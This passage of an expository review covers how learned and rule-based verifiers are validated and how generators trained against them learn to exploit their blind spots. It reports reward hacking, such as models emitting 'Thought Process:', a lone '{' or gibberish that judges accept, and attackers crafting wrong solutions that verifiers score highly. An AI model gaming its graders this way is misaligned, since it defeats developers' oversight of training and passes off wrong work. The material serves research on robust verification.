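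On held-out responses from the same sources, a version with 7 billion parameters was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify, a popular rule-based checker. Much of that gap came from questions outside mathematics, which Math-Verify was not built for. On mathematics alone, the verifier scored 96.4% and Math-Verify 86.7%. When Chen and colleagues tested the verifier on questions from seven other datasets, with responses from all 15 models and four new ones, its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

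The difference between the two checkers was far smaller when they supplied the reward for reinforcement learning than it was in test accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B reached 73.0% accuracy with xVerify and 72.2% with Math-Verify, while Llama3.1-8B reached 61.2% with xVerify and 60.4% with Math-Verify. Chen and colleagues describe this experiment as a proof of concept, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

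The likely reason is that a generator can learn to avoid the answer formats that a rule-based checker wrongly rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi, generators learn to put their answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for. Many of the mistakes that lowered Math-Verify's test score would then stop. This change in the generator's outputs makes the checker more reliable, but a generator that learns to trigger false positives can make training collapse.

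Large differences in accuracy on a fixed set are still informative. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a generator worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Smaller differences are a poor guide to how well a judge will train a generator. In another study they cite, a judge that worked through a checklist scored lower than specialised reward models on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, but trained better generators. Ordinary and adversarially trained reward models can also have nearly equal RewardBench scores.

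### Testing on fresh outputs

An obvious fix, called on-policy refresh, is to keep testing the verifier on new outputs from the current generator and retrain it on them when its results get worse. In the invented example, this would work once ignored conditions made up half of the errors. A sample of 100 incorrect outputs would then contain about 50 of them, and the verifier would accept nearly all of those, so the developers would almost certainly notice the problem. But while ignored conditions are still one error in a thousand, new outputs reveal no more than the original test set did.

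Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) raise a different objection in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*. When a generator improves, it stops making some errors, so its outputs no longer show whether the verifier can detect them.

They study tasks in which a solution must meet two conditions, $F$ and $M$. In their experiment on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, $F$ requires the final answer to be in a box and $M$ requires it to be correct. One verifier scores only $F$. The developers test how well its scores separate solutions that meet both conditions from those that don't, as they might if they had labels only for overall success.

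Their measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful solution scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Every failed solution either violates $F$ or meets $F$ and violates $M$, so the AUC splits into two parts:

$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

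$A_{\text{own}}$ measures how well the verifier separates successful solutions from those that violate $F$, which is its intended task. $A_{\text{cross}}$ measures how well it separates successful solutions from failed ones that meet $F$. The share of failed solutions that meet $F$ is $q$. A perfect format checker gives all boxed answers the same score, so its $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.5 and its AUC is $1 - q/2$.

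Cieślak and Łubiński trained the generator with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse outputs. They then tested the same format verifier on outputs from before and after training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that meet both conditions | 30.2% | 64.7% |
| Solutions with a boxed answer | 42% | 98% |
| Failed solutions with a boxed answer ($q$) | 16% | 96% |
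| $A_{\text{own}}$ | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| $A_{\text{cross}}$ | 0.507 | 0.489 |
| Overall AUC | 0.919 | 0.506 |

The verifier still distinguished boxed from unboxed answers almost perfectly, but its overall AUC had fallen to the level of guessing. A perfect format checker's AUC would have fallen from 0.922 to 0.519 on the same outputs.

The low figure does not show that the verifier is good either. After training, unboxed answers make up only 4% of the failures, so an overall AUC of 0.506 is compatible with any $A_{\text{own}}$ from 0 to 1. Before training, the same reasoning would have put $A_{\text{own}}$ at 0.90 or above.

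The worse of two verifiers can score higher on the test. In an engine-design task, $F$ was whether a design was feasible and $M$ was whether it had the right mass. A learned feasibility verifier had an $A_{\text{own}}$ of 0.966, compared with 1 for an exact check. But its scores also carried a little information about mass, which gave it an $A_{\text{cross}}$ of 0.519 instead of 0.5. The learned verifier therefore has the higher overall AUC whenever $q$ is above 0.64. After the generator's training, $q$ was 0.97, and the overall AUC was 0.532 for the learned verifier and 0.515 for the exact check.

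### What retraining on fresh outputs can destroy

A developer who trusted the falling AUC would retrain the verifier. Cieślak and Łubiński tested the consequences on a task in which language models designed software for processing heart recordings. In this task, $F$ required a design to be valid and to stay within limits on delay, processor cycles and memory. The original verifiers, trained on outputs that the generators produced before their own training, recognised violations of $F$ essentially perfectly.

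After DPO, the generators rarely broke these limits. Among the batches of outputs that the researchers could evaluate, the share with no violations to compare with the successful designs rose from 13% to 100% with a Llama generator and from 36% to 64–72% with a Phi generator.

The researchers then retrained the verifiers in three ways and measured how well each recognised violations in the original generators' outputs. They used two kinds of verifier, a small neural network and a set of decision trees. The figures are AUCs for $F$ alone.

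| Retraining data | Llama, network | Llama, trees | Phi, network | Phi, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original verifier) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fresh outputs, labelled for overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| Fresh outputs, labelled for $F$ | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Fresh and old outputs, labelled for $F$ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Training on labels for overall success harmed the verifiers most, because they learned to reject designs that met $F$ but failed for other reasons. Correct labels prevented most of the harm but not all, because the Llama generator's fresh outputs contained too few violations to learn from. Adding an equal number of old outputs solved the problem in all four cases.

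When a verifier retrained on overall success screened 16 candidate designs, the share of chosen designs that broke the limits also rose, by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points. A rule to retrain whenever overall AUC fell by 0.05 would have replaced all four original verifiers, even though nothing was wrong with them.

An experiment on text suggests that the type of added data matters more than the amount. The verifier had to detect annoyance in short comments, and its training data contained only eight annoyed ones. Adding 80 random comments hardly improved its AUC of 0.545, while adding 80 annoyed comments raised it to 0.606. Training on all the available examples raised it to 0.679.

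Cieślak and Łubiński used small verifiers in these experiments. They did not retrain a verifier the size of a language model or study reinforcement learning with a retrained verifier. The misleading AUC also arises only when a verifier checks one condition but developers test it on whether the whole solution succeeds. A verifier that judges whole solutions and is tested on whether they are correct does not have this mismatch.

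On-policy refresh, which retrains the verifier on the current generator's outputs, can still run short of errors to learn from. If the generator stops making arithmetic slips, developers can no longer use its outputs to test whether the verifier rejects such slips, and retraining on those outputs alone might make the verifier forget how to catch them. This would matter once the verifier had to judge another generator's work. Keeping the old errors in the training data makes on-policy refresh safer, but the method still does not look for errors that the current generator rarely makes.

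### What an informative validation would report

A useful report would give a separate acceptance rate for each kind of error. Developers need to deliberately collect or construct examples of rare errors, because finding 100 examples of an error that makes up 0.1% of the total would otherwise take about 100,000 incorrect solutions. If the verifier rejects all 100 varied examples of one kind, developers can be 95% confident that it accepts less than about 3% of similar examples. Cieślak and Łubiński similarly recommend reporting how common each kind of failure is and testing the verifier on the failures it is meant to catch. If the current generator no longer produces enough of these failures, they suggest adding stored ones in known proportions.

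Using more than one overall measure also helps. *SWE-RM* (2025) compares verifiers for software engineering by AUC, success at choosing among 32 attempts, and calibration error, which is the gap between a verifier's scores and how often solutions with those scores are correct. In one set of tests, verifiers trained on five different mixtures of data had AUCs between 0.802 and 0.814, but calibration errors between 0.034 and 0.138.

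When a verifier supplies the reward, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring its false-positive and false-negative rates on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also recommend reporting a trusted grader's reward alongside the verifier's. In the invented example, the false-positive rate would rise from 3.8% to 49%. The rate for each kind of error would be unchanged, showing that the verifier was the same and that the generator was making more of the errors it misses.

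All of these rates cover errors that somebody anticipated or that a generator happened to make. Finding other errors takes an attacker, and what it finds depends on how hard it searches. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Rajan (2026) of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of programming tasks that uses automated tests to check each repair. The attacker found an incorrect repair that passed the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt per task, and on 28.5% when it could revise its attempts. A report should therefore state how many attempts the attacker had on each problem and whether it could see the verifier's scores. If the attacker finds nothing, that is evidence only about that attacker with the attempts it was allowed.

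## What happens when a generator is optimised against a frozen verifier

A frozen verifier is one whose parameters stay the same while a generator trains against it. The verifier keeps accepting the same kinds of error, and training pushes the generator towards them.

### From a rare false positive to a common one

Suppose a generator is trained with GRPO on a hard problem that it at first solves correctly in only 0.1% of its attempts. In another 1%, it ignores a condition and reaches a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. The verifier rejects the remaining 98.9%.

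1. The generator writes a group of eight solutions. The chance that at least one of them ignores the condition is 7.7%, so this happens in about eight groups out of 100.
2. When it happens, the accepted solution is usually the only one in its group to earn a reward, so it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4 each.
3. The error becomes more probable, so later groups contain it more often and training rewards it more often.

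Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, analyse an idealised family of updates that includes this one:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_t(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the generator answers problem $x$ with solution $y$ after $t$ updates, $r(x,y)$ is the reward of 0 or 1, and $\eta$ is the step size. The sign $\propto$ means the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1. If $e^{\eta} = 3$, each update triples the weight of accepted solutions relative to rejected ones.

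| Updates | Correct | Ignores the condition | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 2.9% | 96.8% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 8.3% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 21.0% | 76.9% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 66.4% | 27.0% |
| 8 | 9.0% | 89.7% | 1.4% |

After three updates, a group of eight solutions has an 85% chance of containing the error. After eight updates, the verifier accepts almost 99% of solutions, but only 9% are correct. The ratio of solutions with the error to correct solutions stays at ten to one throughout, because both get the same reward.

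The same false positive would do little harm on an easier problem. If the generator started with 20% correct solutions and 1% that ignored the condition, about 95% of its solutions would be correct at the end of training.

In this idealised model, correctness on a problem never falls. In real training it can, because an update that favours one solution also changes the probabilities of others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Let $p$ be the share of solutions that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. A dot marks a rate of change. The reward rises while correctness falls when $p$ is rising and

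$$p\,\dot{q} \;>\; (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

The left side is the correctness lost as more of the accepted solutions are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more solutions. Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of solutions and a tenth of those are wrong, so 45% of all solutions are correct. If acceptance rises to 52% and the share of accepted solutions that are wrong rises to 15%, the reward goes up but the share of all solutions that are correct falls to 44.2%.

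Moya and colleagues identify two influences on the wrong share. First, accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so an increase in that share favours a further increase. Second, the effect of an update depends on what correct solutions and accepted errors have in common. A change that makes correct solutions more likely than rejected ones may raise the probability of accepted errors even more, or it may lower that probability and reverse the growth in the wrong share. The analysis assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct solution and that training proceeds in infinitely small steps without sampling noise.

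### Overoptimisation in 2022

Researchers had measured this pattern in language models before verifiers for reasoning became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models that predict which of two responses people will prefer. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and optimised a generator against each proxy.

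The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far the generator had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold score under best-of-*n* selection followed

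$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain has disappeared at twice that distance. The team chose this formula using selections from up to 1,000 samples, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a similar formula fitted, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

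Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, so a larger generator did not overoptimise more. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that other researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

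### Training against learned verifiers

Huang and colleagues also trained generators against learned verifiers. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, on mathematics problems with known answers. A rule-based checker judged every response first, and a learned verifier then judged those the checker rejected.

One learned verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model used without further training, and another was a copy of it fine-tuned on verification. The fine-tuned copy did better in ordinary validation. On responses that the rule-based checker had not accepted, it recognised 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

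The verifier did worse in training. After about 450 iterations, the reward it gave rose sharply, while the reward from GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a trusted grader, fell steeply. The generator had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long gibberish. The generator's best checkpoint averaged 55.6% on six mathematics tests, compared with 57.3% for training with the original model and 55.0% with the rule-based checker alone.

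To compare more verifiers, Huang and colleagues wrote 13 types of deceptive answer and tried them on 471 problems. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 35% of answers with a misleading opening, up from 22% before fine-tuning. xVerify-3B, which Chen and colleagues trained to match final answers, accepted about 1% or less of each main type. It is a discriminative verifier, which outputs a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. When it supplied the reward in a full training run, its score stayed within 0.004 of the trusted grader's.

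Huang and colleagues suggest that a deceptive answer can mislead a verifier by steering its written reasoning, and that training only on the verdict teaches a verifier to ignore irrelevant text. But discriminative verifiers are not safer against every error. A discriminative verifier gave Tim's wrong solution a score of 0.999, while one that wrote out its checks caught the mistake.

A much larger judge can fail just as badly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with rewards from Qwen2.5-72B. The judge was a general language model with no special training as a verifier, instructed to compare each response with a reference answer. The generator's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94.3% of its responses were only "Thought Process:", and another 3% were only "Let's solve this problem step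 by step." The judge marked about 90% of these empty responses as correct.

The same judge was 94.3% accurate on VerifyBench, a standard test of verifiers that use reference answers, so the test did not reveal that it would accept a response with no answer in it. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare the reference with their own answer instead of with the response. In support of this, removing the question from the judge's instructions cut its average acceptance of ten stock responses on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero.

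Developers who read the outputs would notice that "{" is not a solution, but subtler errors can also spread. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to answer medical and scientific questions. A language model judged each answer against a list of criteria, and the researchers compared its verdicts with those of three stronger models. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met.

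With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of this new credit that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The most common fault, in about a third of cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion, a mistake similar to overlooking the word "each".

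### Training against hand-written rules

Rules can have blind spots too. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), the task was to explain the decisions of a program that allows or blocks actions by an AI agent. The program looks at ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the researchers could calculate exactly which ones determined each decision. An explanation scored well if it cited the features that mattered and left out the rest.

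The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against this exact score and against several flawed versions of it. One flawed version measured only recall, the share of the necessary features that an explanation cited. Another checked only that the cited features were enough to settle the decision. Neither penalised irrelevant features. The model's true score was 0.731 at the start.

| Source of the reward | Type | True score after training |
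|---|---|---|
| Exact score | Rule | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Recall only | Rule | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency only | Rule | 0.667 and 0.639 (two runs) |
| Correct decision only | Rule | 0.714 |
| Exact score, with a language model identifying the cited features | Partly learned | 0.865 |

The recall rule gave the trained model a score of 0.974 when its true score was 0.692, and the sufficiency rule gave 0.940 when the true score was 0.667. In both cases, the model had learned to cite more features. One explanation cited eight when only three mattered.

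The version with a language model did no measurable harm. Arunkumar and colleagues also tested how often each verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher, and the language-model version did so for only 9% of pairs. It tended to score explanations slightly too low. But this result comes from one training run.

In a second implementation, training with the sufficiency rule gave a worse true score than training with the exact score in all ten comparisons. The difference was smaller, 0.02 to 0.10 rather than 0.22, and the researchers could not explain why.

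### Which errors a generator exploits

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, started with a perfect rule-based checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added errors to it. With the perfect checker, their two generators improved from about 20% to 90% correct. The added errors had very different effects:

- Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy.
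- Systematic false negatives also caused mainly delay. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one generator learned to answer in Chinese.
- When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps and accuracy stalled.
- When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", accuracy also stalled. With the word "python", it collapsed.

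Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the perfect checker.

A generator cannot learn to trigger a verifier's random errors, because nothing in a solution predicts them. If an error depends on a particular word, the generator can learn to write that word, and the effect on its solutions depends on what else it writes along with the word. A generator that opened with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic. One that wrote "python" produced code it could not run and made up the result, giving −33.054 instead of 79.637 for the sum above.

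Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

$S_t$ is the set of sampled solutions that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that solution $y$ would have with a perfect checker. A positive value means solutions with the trigger are better than average. The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse, and those with a positive value led to a plateau. Once every solution in a group contains the trigger, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and learning stops.

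Rare triggers with a positive value also spread, because the generator learned them along with correct behaviour. Rare triggers with a negative value faded and did no harm. When a trigger is rare, most rewards go to correct solutions, and reinforcing those makes the behaviour around the trigger even rarer.

The checker's initial false-positive rate predicted the generators' final accuracy poorly. In one test, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted by keeping only those on one side of the correct answer. This lowered the initial false-positive rate, but the generators ended up less accurate, probably because the reward now pushed their answers consistently too high or too low.

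Random errors can also be harmful. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of problems, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of problems.

### False positives that did little harm

Some verifier errors that look exploitable have little effect. Gupta and Joshi describe training on programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through. The faulty tests inflated the reward by about eight percentage points but did not change accuracy on held-out tasks, and the amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 steps. In another experiment they cite, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. Generators exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

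Whether training collapses also depends partly on chance. With one judge that accepted empty outputs, only five of ten otherwise identical training runs on MATH collapsed. Huang and colleagues saw no hacking of the original 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, even though it accepted 24% of the nearly empty answers they tested it with. They think their generator was too weak to exploit it. If so, a stronger generator could exploit a verifier that had seemed safe with a weaker one.

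### Errors shared across problems

Li and colleagues offer a possible reason why some false positives spread and others die out. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with two-digit answers. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. This wrong answer was different for every problem in one version and the same for all 64 in another. The verifier accepted the same number of wrong answers in both versions.

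Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when the wrong answers were all different. When they were all the same, the share ended at 16% on average, though individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With a step size three times as large, the share rose in all ten runs when the wrong answers were all the same, by 60 percentage points on average, but still fell when they were all different.

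This happens because all the problems use the same network, so rewarding an answer to one problem also makes it more likely on others. These effects reinforce each other if the verifier accepts the answer on every problem, but if it accepts the answer on only one, the penalties from the other 63 make it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared an error no longer mattered.

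This affects which blind spots developers should fix first. In a further experiment, the verifier had both kinds of error, and the researchers removed either the shared error or an equal number of separate ones. Both repairs left the verifier with the same number of false positives, but removing the shared error led to 98.7% accuracy after training, compared with 90.9% for the separate ones. With the larger step size, the gap was 38 percentage points.

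"Thought Process:" is an extreme case of a shared error, since Zhao and colleagues' judge accepted it on most questions. The theory's prediction is less clear for a habit such as ignoring conditions, which produces different text on every problem. In the multiplication experiment, a shared error was always the same two digits. Nobody has yet tested the explanation on a full-sized language model.

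### Staying close to the starting model

A common defence is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the generator moves away from its starting point. Training then maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the overoptimisation formula.) The best possible generator under this rule is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

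The penalty limits how much more likely accepted solutions can become, whether or not they are correct. In the example where 0.1% of solutions are correct and 1% ignore a condition, setting $\beta$ to 0.5 would limit the errors to 6.9%, but it would also limit correct solutions to 0.7%. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.1 would raise correct solutions to 9% and errors to 91%.

In experiments, the penalty mostly limits how far training goes. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early, because a generator at a given divergence had the same gold score with or without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Zhao and colleagues' generator still collapsed with a small penalty (coefficient 0.01).

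A penalty can preserve errors that training would have removed. In the multiplication experiment with a different wrong answer for each problem, raising $\beta$ to 0.3 kept the share of wrong answers at its starting level and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

### Combining several verifiers

Another defence is to average several verifiers' scores or take a majority vote. This works well if the verifiers make different mistakes. Suppose five verifiers each accept 10% of the solutions that ignore a condition. If their errors are independent, a majority accepts only 0.9% of these solutions, but if they all accept the same 10%, the majority does too.

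Real verifiers share some of their errors but not all. Eisenstein and colleagues found that equally accurate reward models often disagreed, and that combining them reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Gupta and Joshi report that the errors of nine leading language models used as judges overlapped so much that together the models were worth about two independent votes. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weaker judge made about seven times as many wrong acceptances as their stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions of each type. Combining the two judges might therefore leave many of the same errors undetected.

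Asking one judge several times is even less reliable. Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B write out its reasoning five times and take a majority vote. This cut its average acceptance of the ten stock responses from 51% to 5% on a set of general questions, but raised it from 88% to 96% on GSM8K.

Moya and colleagues prove that no method relying only on the generator and the verifier's rewards can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct solutions. Suppose a verifier accepts solutions A and B, and one of them is wrong. The rewards are the same whichever one it is, so nothing recorded during training shows which. Making B rarer removes an error if B is wrong, but removes a correct solution if A is wrong. The result applies to any combination of the defences above, because a KL penalty uses only the generator and the rewards, and an average of frozen verifiers is itself a frozen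 verifier.

Getting past this limit requires new information about which accepted solutions are wrong. Moya and colleagues added correctness labels for some of the accepted solutions, which let them reduce errors and increase correctness at the same time. Egashira and colleagues instead switched back to their perfect checker on some training steps. Using it on every tenth step prevented most of the harm from errors that had caused a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the generators usually kept producing the trigger, but now with correct arithmetic.

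## How an attacker searches for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts

Labels on accepted solutions help most when many of those solutions are wrong, and an attacker produces wrong ones on purpose. Given a problem $x$, it looks for a solution $y$ that is incorrect but that the verifier scores highly, usually while staying close to ordinary text. If the attacker is a trained model $\pi$, we can write its task as:

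$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,w(x,y)\, r_\theta(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the verifier's score, and $w(x,y)$ is 1 if the solution is wrong and 0 if it is correct. The value of $w$ must come from a check other than the verifier. The last term is the KL penalty on the attacker for moving away from a starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The verifier's parameters $\theta$ stay fixed during the search. The solutions the attacker learns to write make up its attack distribution, which depends on the verifier it trained against.

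### Why each part is needed

Without $w$, the formula describes an ordinary generator, and the search can end at correct solutions. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a generator against a reward model as a baseline for their attacker, using three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The generator's responses were often still good, with small quirks such as too much formatting. If developers labelled such responses incorrect and retrained the verifier on them, it would learn to reject good work.

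Leaving out $w$ matters less on problems the generator cannot solve. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on problems from AIME 2024, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. Accuracy never rose above about 4%, so nearly every solution that earned a high score was wrong. Against a Skywork verifier, the model learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning that scored above 0.8. When the researchers reworded the model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, 43% of the gain in score disappeared. Against a Qwen verifier, the model learned to write only a sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which scored 1.0.

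Without the verifier's score, training would not push the attacker toward errors that the verifier misses. Most of the attacker's mistakes would already be rejected, so training on them would improve the verifier very little.

Without the KL penalty, the search may return text that no generator would normally write. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found gibberish that a leading reward model scored above GPT-5's answers at least 97.6% of the time, although the same model gave random tokens low scores. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed mathematical solutions. On eight solutions not used in the search, the average score from the smaller of two Skywork verifiers rose from 0.31 to 0.92, while the larger one's rose only from 0.32 to 0.38. The Qwen verifier's average score fell slightly.

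Retraining on gibberish might teach a verifier only to reject gibberish. But generators do sometimes drift into strange outputs. Huang and colleagues' generator learned to write a single "{", and an attacker strongly penalized for straying from normal solutions would probably never find that weakness.

### What the search adds to on-policy refresh

With on-policy refresh, the verifier sees each kind of error about as often as the generator makes it. An attacker makes an error more often if the verifier accepts it.

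The invented verifier with the 3.8% false-positive rate accepts 95% of solutions that ignore a condition, but these make up only 0.1% of the generator's errors. Suppose an attacker starts with the same mix of errors as the generator and writes only wrong solutions. Each update multiplies the probability of each kind of error by $3^{a}$, where $a$ is the share of such errors that the verifier accepts, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Before rescaling, the probability of ignoring a condition is multiplied by 2.84 and that of an arithmetic slip by 1.02.

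| Updates | Share of the attacker's errors that ignore a condition | Share of the attacker's errors that the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 29% | 30% |
| 8 | 75% | 72% |
| 10 | 96% | 91% |

After eight updates, about 750 of 1,000 solutions from the attacker would ignore a condition, compared with about one of 1,000 incorrect solutions found by on-policy refresh. The verifier is the same in every row, so the 91% applies only to this attacker's solutions and is not an estimate of how often the verifier will fail on ordinary work.

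The calculation also assumes that the attacker occasionally ignores a condition at the start of training. If it never did, training would have nothing to reinforce. An attacker can therefore miss a blind spot, however long it trains, because it never produces the error that would expose it.

### Rewarding subtle mistakes

In mathematics, an attacker can start from a correct solution and introduce an error into one step. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to do this. The model gets a reward of +1 for a wrong step that the verifier accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the verifier catches, and −1 for a step that is still correct. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting version, and another term rewards variety.

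*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar attacker but gives it a reward of −1 both when the step remains correct and when the verifier catches the error. This changes which mistakes are worth trying. Suppose a crude error always makes the step wrong, but the verifier accepts it only 5% of the time. A subtle change makes the step wrong 70% of the time, and the verifier accepts 40% of those wrong steps, so the subtle change succeeds in 28% of attempts, compared with 5% for the crude error.

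| | Crude error | Subtle change |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 5% | 28% |
| Average reward if a caught error earns 0 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Average reward if a caught error earns −1 | −0.90 | −0.44 |

If caught errors get a reward of 0, the attacker does better with the crude error, because a subtle change might leave the step correct. If caught errors and harmless changes both get −1, it does better with the subtle change. SPC also balances the outcomes directly by training the attacker on equal numbers of successes, caught errors and harmless changes.

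Juneja and colleagues' attacker made subtler errors over time. On a problem about rolling a die, it at first miscounted the odd faces, later misread one of the rules, and by the end took a plain average where the problem needed a weighted one.

But the verifier trained against this attacker still accepted solutions that used a theorem where it did not apply. One applied a test for alternating series to a series that does not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect their attacker had trouble writing such errors, possibly because the model was too small.

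### Editing existing text

A simpler attacker takes an existing response and changes words or characters, keeping the changes that raise the score. If the original response is bad and the edits are small, the result is usually still bad, so it is easy to label.

This kind of search can be effective with enough attempts. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked a 3-billion-parameter reward model on 100 prompts where it had ranked a good response above three bad ones. They edited the bad responses, trying 256 variants at each of up to 512 steps. Depending on the type of edit, 93% to 99% of the edited responses scored higher than the good one. Even random typos and word swaps succeeded 93% of the time.

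Random edits can sometimes find a reward model's failures. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) reports that they worked about as well as a search guided by the reward model on responses that people don't prefer, but that only the guided search worked well on responses that people prefer.

Editing is less suited to finding new errors in reasoning. In the wrong solution to Tim's streaming problem, every later number follows from the mistaken bundle price. Changing only that price in the correct solution would contradict the next line, so a verifier that checks for consistency would probably give it a lower score. A search that keeps only improvements would undo the change. A language model can instead make the mistake once and write the rest of the solution to match.

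### People as attackers

People can also write an error and continue the solution from it, and they can judge for themselves whether the result is wrong. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used human attackers on a task outside mathematics. A language model proposed a sentence to continue a story, and a classifier had to reject the sentence if it introduced an injury. The classifier estimated the probability of an injury, so an attack succeeded when a sentence introduced an injury but received a low estimate.

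The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples, mostly continuations of fan fiction. They then attacked it in three rounds, adding the new examples to the training data after each one:

1. Contractors wrote their own examples. They could submit one if they believed it contained an injury and the classifier scored it below 0.05.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these examples, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier.
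3. Contractors rewrote examples with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

Other people checked the labels. The average time to find a successful attack rose from 13 minutes against the original classifier to 26 minutes against the final one when attackers used the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 when they didn't.

The final classifier was harder to attack but did no better than the original on a test of ordinary text. Each classifier missed two of the 2,447 injuries in a large sample of normal continuations, though so few errors can't rule out a difference between them.

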